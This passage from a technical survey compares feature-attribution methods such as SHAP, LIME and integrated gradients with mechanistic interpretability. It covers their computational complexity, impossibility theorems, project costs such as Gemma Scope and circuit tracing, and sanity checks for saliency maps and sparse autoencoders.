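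Their main theorem assumes that the features are statistically independent. In that case, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, give or take a polynomial amount of work. One half of the proof is short. SHAP values sum to the output minus the average output, so anyone who has them can find the average by subtraction. The other half runs from averages to SHAP values. For a function $G$ of $n$ yes-or-no features, let $v_k$ be the sum of $G$'s expected outputs over all the ways of fixing $k$ features at their actual values. Now shift every feature's probabilities towards its actual value by an amount that depends on a number $z$, and write $\mathbf{E}_z[G]$ for the average output after the shift. Then

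$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\, \mathbf{E}_z[G].$$

Choosing $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the $v_k$. Doing this once with the feature of interest switched on and once with it off gives that feature's Shapley value. Computing a few dozen averages can therefore replace evaluating a billion subsets, provided the averages are easy to compute.

They are easy for linear regression, decision trees and random forests. But for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, computing the average is #P-hard. A neuron with a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation function is a logistic regression, so the same holds for networks of such neurons.

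Computing SHAP values is harder when the features are not independent. If all the features depend on one common variable, deciding whether a SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a trivial model that outputs one of its own features. Many analysts use the training data as the distribution. One pass through the data then gives any model's average output, but computing the SHAP values is still #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that a well-known SHAP algorithm for decision trees cannot be fixed to compute exact values in polynomial time.

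We can learn little from these proofs about how much computation a typical explanation takes. The proof for logistic regression relies on the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 yes-or-no features and weights between −5 and 5, rounded to three decimals. The weighted sum can then take only about a million values, and a computer can find the probability of each in roughly 100 million steps by adding one feature at a time. It can then calculate the average output from these probabilities, without going through all $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

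Estimates also take little computation. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and absent features take their values from a randomly chosen reference input. To estimate the value for one feature, one can draw a random order of the features, measure how much the output changes when that feature joins those before it, and average many such measurements. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 draws (6,000 model runs) put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability, however many features there are. This helps less with the version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, because one must then draw realistic values for the absent features given the present ones.

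### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

A correct attribution can still be useless for answering the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete (the features' shares sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

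The user in their theorem wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, and both refer to the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

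$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Two tiny networks with one input show why. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the input from $x = 1$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The general proof works in the same way: whatever the model does near the input, changing it further away can give the attribution any value. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. The proof needs a feature that can vary continuously, a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include the changed functions. Ordinary ReLU networks meet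 the last condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient doesn't depend on the distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change. It can fail for larger changes, as it does wherever an output has levelled off.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, since training may seldom produce a network as awkward as $g$. For the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost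 every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result matters less than it may seem to, because each feature was a single pixel and few users ask about single pixels.

Like the two zeros in the two-input network, these attributions are correct but can lead people to a wrong conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That inference needs further assumptions about the model.

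To answer a specific question about a model, a user can run it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output can't change faster than the input, and ask whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such sensitivity after five random trials, with no false alarms. For ten features together, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, because the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

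*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when two features carry nearly the same information, such as a person's age and years of work experience. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. One training run may produce a model that relies on age, and another an equally accurate model that relies on work experience, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs and is therefore unstable. The proof takes four lines, and its author has checked it with the proof assistant Lean. An analyst can avoid the problem by declaring the two features tied, which is often the sensible thing to report anyway.

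### The search for circuits

Mechanistic researchers also face a search problem. A network with 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ subsets of neurons, any of which might be the circuit behind a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search in multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of every standard language model. The table gives some of their results. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and its solutions are easy to check.

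| Task | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose patching carries over another run's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the circuits of limited size that reproduce the output | #P-complete | #P-hard |
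| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Polynomial | Open |

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough, at least in the senses of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examined. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more computing time. Randomised algorithms that are usually right or usually fast don't help either. These results all depend on standard assumptions, such as that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

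The fifth task is easy because it requires much less. If you remove the neurons one at a time, in any fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network reproduces the output and the empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a removal among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The circuit left just before that removal is called quasi-minimal. Removing that one neuron would break it, but it may also contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

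Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can look convincing on the tested inputs but still contain components that do nothing, or fail on other inputs.

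Researchers can find somewhat better circuits by using more computation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare procedures by how often they must check whether a candidate circuit is faithful. Their procedure for finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed without making it unfaithful needs a number of checks that can grow with the square of the number of components, or on the order of a million for 1,000 components. Even this circuit may be larger than necessary. In a toy example, three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. Their outputs are combined by exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together does not.

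Each check can also take a lot of computation. The usual one compares the circuit with the model on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software to prove that the two agree, within a tolerance, over a continuous range of inputs. They report that even infinitesimal changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling. Their proofs are for image models of the kind commonly used to test verification software, which are tiny compared with large language models.

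As with SHAP, the hardness proofs don't show how hard the problem typically is. Trained networks may have an internal structure that makes circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Several of the problems for known inputs can also be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well. Adolfi and colleagues accept both points but consider the evidence so far unfavourable, since existing search methods often return circuits that are inconsistent with each other or with the model. Researchers keep developing faster methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a bound on running time doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest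 faithful one.

### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Even with unlimited computing power, a search may find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

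Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in those circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The two-input network from the start shows how these labels can be ambiguous. Its unit $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it computes OR if it counts as "on" above 0.5 and AND if the threshold is 1.5. In this network, the AND reading fails because $h_2$ also computes AND, and the two labels together would not determine the output. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, many readings passed this kind of test, with an average of 535.8 per circuit and 45,543 in total.

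They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They counted a match as perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

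These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one superfluous neuron count as two explanations, as does the same algorithm found in two locations. A circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the full network relies on, so stricter tests could eliminate many candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because this did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

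It is unclear how far the result carries over to large models, where nobody can list all the candidates. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes cases where doing the analysis differently gives a different circuit for the same language-model behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Barez and colleagues list a similar concern about sparse autoencoders, whose learned features can change from one training run to the next.

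Whether it matters that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests depends on the purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and give identical predictions, and an engineer may accept any circuit that predicts a model's behaviour and lets her change it. It matters more to a safety inspector who wants to know whether a model reaches acceptable answers by an acceptable route, because the inspector learns very little if two incompatible explanations pass every test and only one is reassuring.

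### Where theory leaves the comparison

The proofs give no general reason to think questions about a network's internals are harder than questions about its inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of input values that fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. Finding one of limited size is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

Attribution has an advantage when an estimate is enough. A few thousand model runs can estimate a Shapley value within a known margin of error, at least when absent features take values from reference inputs. There is no comparable guarantee for the smallest circuit. But even a precise estimate of a Shapley value may not answer the user's question. Mechanistic researchers can also get quick results if they accept a quasi-minimal circuit for known inputs, though much of that circuit may be unnecessary.

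Each approach therefore takes little computation only for restricted questions. If the question is as narrow as whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision, running the model once more gives a definite answer with less computation than either attribution or circuit discovery. The argument for mechanistic work rests on broader questions about inputs that nobody has thought to try. The theory offers no efficient way to guarantee answers to those questions. The number of test runs can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding a small circuit that holds for every input is among the hardest problems that Adolfi and colleagues analysed.

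## What real projects have cost

How much computing power an output-explaining method needs depends almost entirely on how many times it runs the model, so it is easy to estimate. Mechanistic projects also spend heavily on tools before analysis can begin, and on people to interpret the results. Few projects publish all these costs, so parts of the comparison rest on assumptions.

### Attributions for a few cents

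A forward pass runs the model once on an input. Calculating a gradient takes a forward pass and then a backward pass through the layers, which takes about as much computation as the forward pass if only the gradient with respect to the input is needed. Integrated gradients repeats both passes 20 to 300 times. LIME runs a forward pass for each variant of the input, often thousands in all. Estimating Shapley values for all $d$ features from random orderings of the features takes $d + 1$ forward passes per ordering.

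Suppose an analyst wants to explain how Gemma 2 9B, an open Google language model with about 9 billion parameters, classifies a text of 500 tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

$$2 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times 500 = 9\times10^{12}\ \text{operations}.$$

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about $5\times10^{14}$ operations per second at half its peak speed, so the pass takes about 0.018 seconds. The table assumes the chip rents for 3 dollars an hour and that the analyst divides the text into 100 features.

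| Method | Model runs | Chip time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.04 seconds | 0.003 cents |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.7 to 11 seconds | 0.06 to 0.9 cents |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 2,020 forward | 36 seconds | 3 cents |
| LIME, 5,000 variants | 5,000 forward | 90 seconds | 7.5 cents |
| Shapley values, 3,000 random orders | 303,000 forward | 91 minutes | 4.55 dollars |

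The two Shapley rows differ in precision. Hoeffding's inequality gives the 0.05 margin mentioned earlier for 3,000 orders and a margin of 0.61 for 20 orders, although the actual error with 20 is usually much smaller.

These figures are optimistic, because a chip reaches half its peak speed only when it processes many inputs together. A model with 70 billion parameters would cost about eight times as much. LIME and sampled Shapley values don't require the model's weights, so the analyst could also use a company's paid interface. At 1 dollar per million tokens, the LIME explanation would cost 2.50 dollars.

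### The price of a dictionary

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed figures for one mechanistic project, Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that the main release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 autoencoders. Each was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk.

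GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations to train, so Gemma Scope took at least $6\times10^{22}$. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts the total at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same number. On the H100s assumed above, that much computation would take about 35,000 chip-hours and cost 105,000 dollars, as much as 1.4 million of the LIME explanations in the table. Google DeepMind used its own chips, so its actual cost was different.

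Storage could cost even more than computing. The activations from a single location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for 8 billion tokens, fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept them so they could retrain autoencoders with different settings. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again, and they expect this to hold in general. It may not hold for a university that rents its disks. At 20 dollars per terabyte per month, a typical cloud price, 100 tebibytes cost about 2,200 dollars a month, while running 8 billion tokens through the model again takes about 80 chip-hours, or 240 dollars. Storing all 20 pebibytes would cost 450,000 dollars a month at that price, over four times the total for computing.

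The team also had to solve engineering problems that smaller groups might struggle with. Training just one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B meant reading more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips busy, so the team built servers that let several training jobs share the same data stream.

The next release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the announcement, it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the previous release, and training over 1 trillion parameters. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the computation used.

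Much of the added difficulty came from tools that span several layers. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts a block of neurons' output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. A 26-layer model therefore needs 351 blocks of output weights instead of 26, and a 62-layer model needs 1,953 instead of 62. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe specialised code that makes the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model size, they also trained a related tool that covers just four layers.

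Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 H100 hours, according to an estimate by the method's developers. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate about 3,840 hours. At $3 an hour, these runs would cost about $630 and $11,500, which a university group could afford if it got the settings right on the first attempt.

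Later researchers can avoid most of these costs because anyone may download the Gemma Scope tools. Anthropic has also released a free library for analysing popular open models, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Each question still takes some computing, however. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can become very expensive on the bigger models and suggests using dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000. The free tools also work only for particular models, and those for Gemma 3 came out in December 2025, nine months after Google released the model.

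### Hours of reading for one prompt

Before researchers had dictionaries for large models, they looked for circuits among the original components. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by critics of the field, describes the work as an intensive, months-long effort. The team found a group of components that seemed to carry out the task, but they performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. The critics conclude that the explanation was only partial and doubt that such work is practical for large models.

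Anthropic's circuit tracing automates much of this search. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons. For each prompt, they added error terms to correct for the difference between the transcoder and the neurons, and copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text. Software then drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer and removed the less important ones.

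In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features appear to activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". People had to read example texts to work out what the features represented, and they had to sort related features into groups. The researchers then tested this explanation on Claude itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

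Most of the human effort goes into making sense of the graph. Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours to understand a circuit, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues add that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an analysis takes three hours, and failures take as long as successes, the average for a satisfying account is

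$$\frac{3\ \text{hours}}{0.25} = 12\ \text{hours}.$$

At 100 dollars an hour, that is 1,200 dollars of labour, or 16,000 times the price of the computing for one LIME explanation. The true average may be lower, since an experienced researcher can abandon a hopeless graph early. The success rate is a rough estimate by the method's developers, who also decided what counted as satisfying. They say even their best cases explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

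The months spent on Chinchilla and the hours spent on circuit tracing aren't directly comparable, because the Chinchilla team tried to explain a whole task, whereas an attribution graph explains the response to one prompt. Circuit tracing also works poorly when the important step depends on attention, because it copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose "B" because a feature marked B as the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which is the main thing to explain in the kind of task the Chinchilla team studied.

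A good account of one prompt may not apply to similar ones either. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Someone who wants to know how a model performs a task in general may therefore need to analyse many prompts. At the rate above, twenty satisfying accounts would take 240 hours if nothing learned from one helped with the next.

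### Letting language models do the work

Labeling a dictionary of 30 million features by hand would take 500,000 hours at one minute per feature, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers therefore ask language models to write the labels, then test how well each label predicts when its feature is active.

In one test that Lieberum and colleagues report, a language model writes an explanation of a feature and then uses that explanation to guess how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat{c}_t$ and the actual activations $c_t$, whose averages are $m_{\hat{c}}$ and $m_c$:

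$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{c}_t - m_{\hat{c}})(c_t - m_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{c}_t - m_{\hat{c}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - m_c)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, while 0 means there is no linear relationship. People also rated how interpretable the features were. The three types of sparse autoencoder being compared scored similarly on both tests.

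For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used automated scoring instead of human raters. A language model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and writes an explanation. A model then has to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a shuffled list. Rarely active features tended to score slightly better.

A high score in this kind of test doesn't guarantee an accurate label. Suppose a feature responds only to Italian recipes, but its label is "food". If the inactive passages come from random web pages, few of them will mention food, so the label will separate the active passages from the inactive ones almost perfectly. It would still mislead a researcher who wanted to know how the model handles French recipes.

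People make similar mistakes when they label features. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds numbers, they could check each feature against every sum in the range they examined, and they found many errors in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Most subjects don't allow such a complete check, so wrong labels are harder to notice.

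Automated labelling is fairly affordable. If labelling and testing a feature takes 4,000 tokens, and a small language model costs $0.50 per million tokens, then processing 30 million features costs about $60,000. But good labels save only part of the few hours it takes to analyse a circuit, because someone still has to group the features, follow the paths between them and choose which interventions to try.

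AI agents might take over these steps too. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that AI could help researchers move from analyzing short prompts to analyzing the thousands of words that newer models produce when they reason. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six directions for the field and propose guardrails for it.

The saving would depend on how much checking the agents' work needs. If an agent analyses prompts for a few dollars each, a quarter of its accounts are correct, and a person can check one in an hour, each correct account takes four hours of human work instead of twelve. Checking faster would reduce those hours further, but if the person missed errors, some of the accepted explanations would be false. Language models have become much better at research since Anthropic made its estimate in early 2025, so the human hours may already have fallen. The scores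 for automated labels can't be used to work out by how much, because they measure single labels and not finished accounts of a circuit.

### Reusing the work on another model

Researchers could also save effort, as Kästner and Crook hope, by applying what they learn about one model to another. This should be easiest between a base model and the chat model that developers make by training it further on conversations. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, replaced some of its activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Autoencoders trained on the base model worsened predictions only slightly more than those trained on the chat model.

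The result was less encouraging when they measured the reconstructions directly. They calculated the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the error of the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{a}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a}\rVert^2}$$

This counts every error, including those that barely affect the next token. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, a borrowed dictionary is good enough for many questions about abilities the base model already had. It is less suitable for studying what chat training added, such as refusing dangerous requests.

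McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders trained on the base Gemma 3 models and trained them further on the chat models' responses. This was faster than training new ones from scratch, but they still had to produce a separate version of each autoencoder for the chat models. Even within one model, an autoencoder may work less well on some kinds of text. The first Gemma Scope autoencoders did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to training text that was mostly English.

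A dictionary does not carry over directly to a larger model. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers and Gemma 2 9B with 3,584, so an autoencoder built for one cannot process the other's activations. Even when two models use lists of the same length, the entries usually have different meanings because the models were trained separately. Google DeepMind therefore trained new dictionaries for each size of Gemma.

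Knowledge of a circuit may transfer better than the dictionary. Tigges and colleagues found that many known circuits are consistent across model sizes and at different points in training. A researcher who knows what to look for can skip some of the exploration, but still has to locate the relevant parts in the new model and repeat the tests. There is less evidence for transfer between models from different companies. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers in the same way that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

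### Costs that nobody publishes

Salaries are probably the largest missing item. Lieberum and colleagues describe what each of the ten authors did, but not how long it took. If each had spent three months on Gemma Scope, at 300,000 dollars a year for pay and overheads, the labour would have cost 750,000 dollars, about seven times the estimate for computing. The paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku lists 27 authors, and estimating its labour would take the same guesswork.

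The cost of failed projects is also hard to estimate, because researchers seldom report what they spent on methods they abandoned. Lindsey and colleagues do give a rough success rate for prompts. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team now gives lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but doesn't say how much that research cost. AI Frontiers says that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars on interpretability over about fifteen years. It gives no breakdown, and its list of disappointing methods includes saliency maps, which are a form of feature attribution, so the total can't be used as the cost of mechanistic work alone.

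The table's figures for explaining outputs also leave out the labour of validating attributions. The few cents listed buy a set of scores, which may not answer the user's question. To check, an analyst might try another baseline, run the model on altered inputs or compare two methods. Half an hour of this at 100 dollars an hour costs 50 dollars, over 600 times the computing cost of a LIME explanation. A bank that refuses 100,000 loans a year would spend 5 million dollars checking every explanation this way. It would more likely check a sample of 500 for 25,000 dollars, rely on the method for the rest, and repeat the check whenever it retrained the model.

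## Tests of whether explanations reflect the model

Checking an explanation is useful only if the check can expose a wrong one. Researchers have no known correct explanation of an ordinary trained network to compare against, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. In one test that works for both approaches, researchers destroy what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change.

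### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which show each pixel's attribution as an image, reflect the model. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

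Maps of the plain gradient changed a great deal in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its crisp outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network.

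Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signs of the scores changed almost at once. The formula explains why. Each pixel's score is $x_i - x'_i$ multiplied by an average gradient, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero, whatever the weights are. Take a handwritten digit on a black background, with a black baseline, and let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with ink on them. If two unrelated networks give the ink pixels random scores, the rank correlation between the two maps, ignoring signs, is about

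$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this gives 0.98, although the maps share only the shape of the digit. If the comparison keeps the signs, and positive and negative scores are equally likely, the correlation is zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study in which integrated gradients passed the test once the researchers compared signed scores.

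Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images may have decided the outcome. A typical test photograph contains one centred object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. A good method would then produce similar maps for both. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, they combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the other.

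Binder and colleagues found a flaw in the scoring. A method does well if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and a common measure of similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. A map of pure noise has no covariance with any other map, so this factor is close to zero and noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and checked whether the output changed most where the scores were highest, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They also showed that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful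 map should stay partly the same.

Given these replies, a map that stays much the same after randomisation is a reason to suspect the method but doesn't prove it is bad, and a map that changes may be only noise. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image-classification method.

### Interpretable features in random language models

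Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on activations from copies of the models with random weights, and from a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a label, then used it to judge whether the marked words in a passage had activated the feature.

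In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models. One feature from a random model responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A likely reason for the high scores is that a random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears. The autoencoder can then find a feature for that word, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity well.

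Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the models. Let $p_t$ be token $t$'s share of a feature's total activation over its strongest examples. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, the average entropy increased in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and an accurate label, which a detector for one word cannot have. Heap and colleagues stress that their result counts against the usual scores and doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find what a model has learned.

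Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but restricted the autoencoders. They fixed at random either the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction or the pattern that activates it. In a more lenient version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. According to their summary, the restricted autoencoders nearly matched normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). The restricted ones did equally well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

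This is less damaging than it sounds, because at least the editing result comes from the lenient version. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have turned by 37 degrees. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction can still learn a lot within the limit. Training the directions evidently matters, since with completely fixed directions the editing score fell to about 0.6, and the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

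Some results are a problem even for the strict version. At one setting, fixed random directions detected concepts with a single feature as well as trained ones did. Both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Missing rare features is a serious limitation for safety work, where the feature that matters may seldom be active. They suggest anyone proposing a new autoencoder should show that it clearly beats the restricted versions.

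### Changing the method, the seed or the dataset

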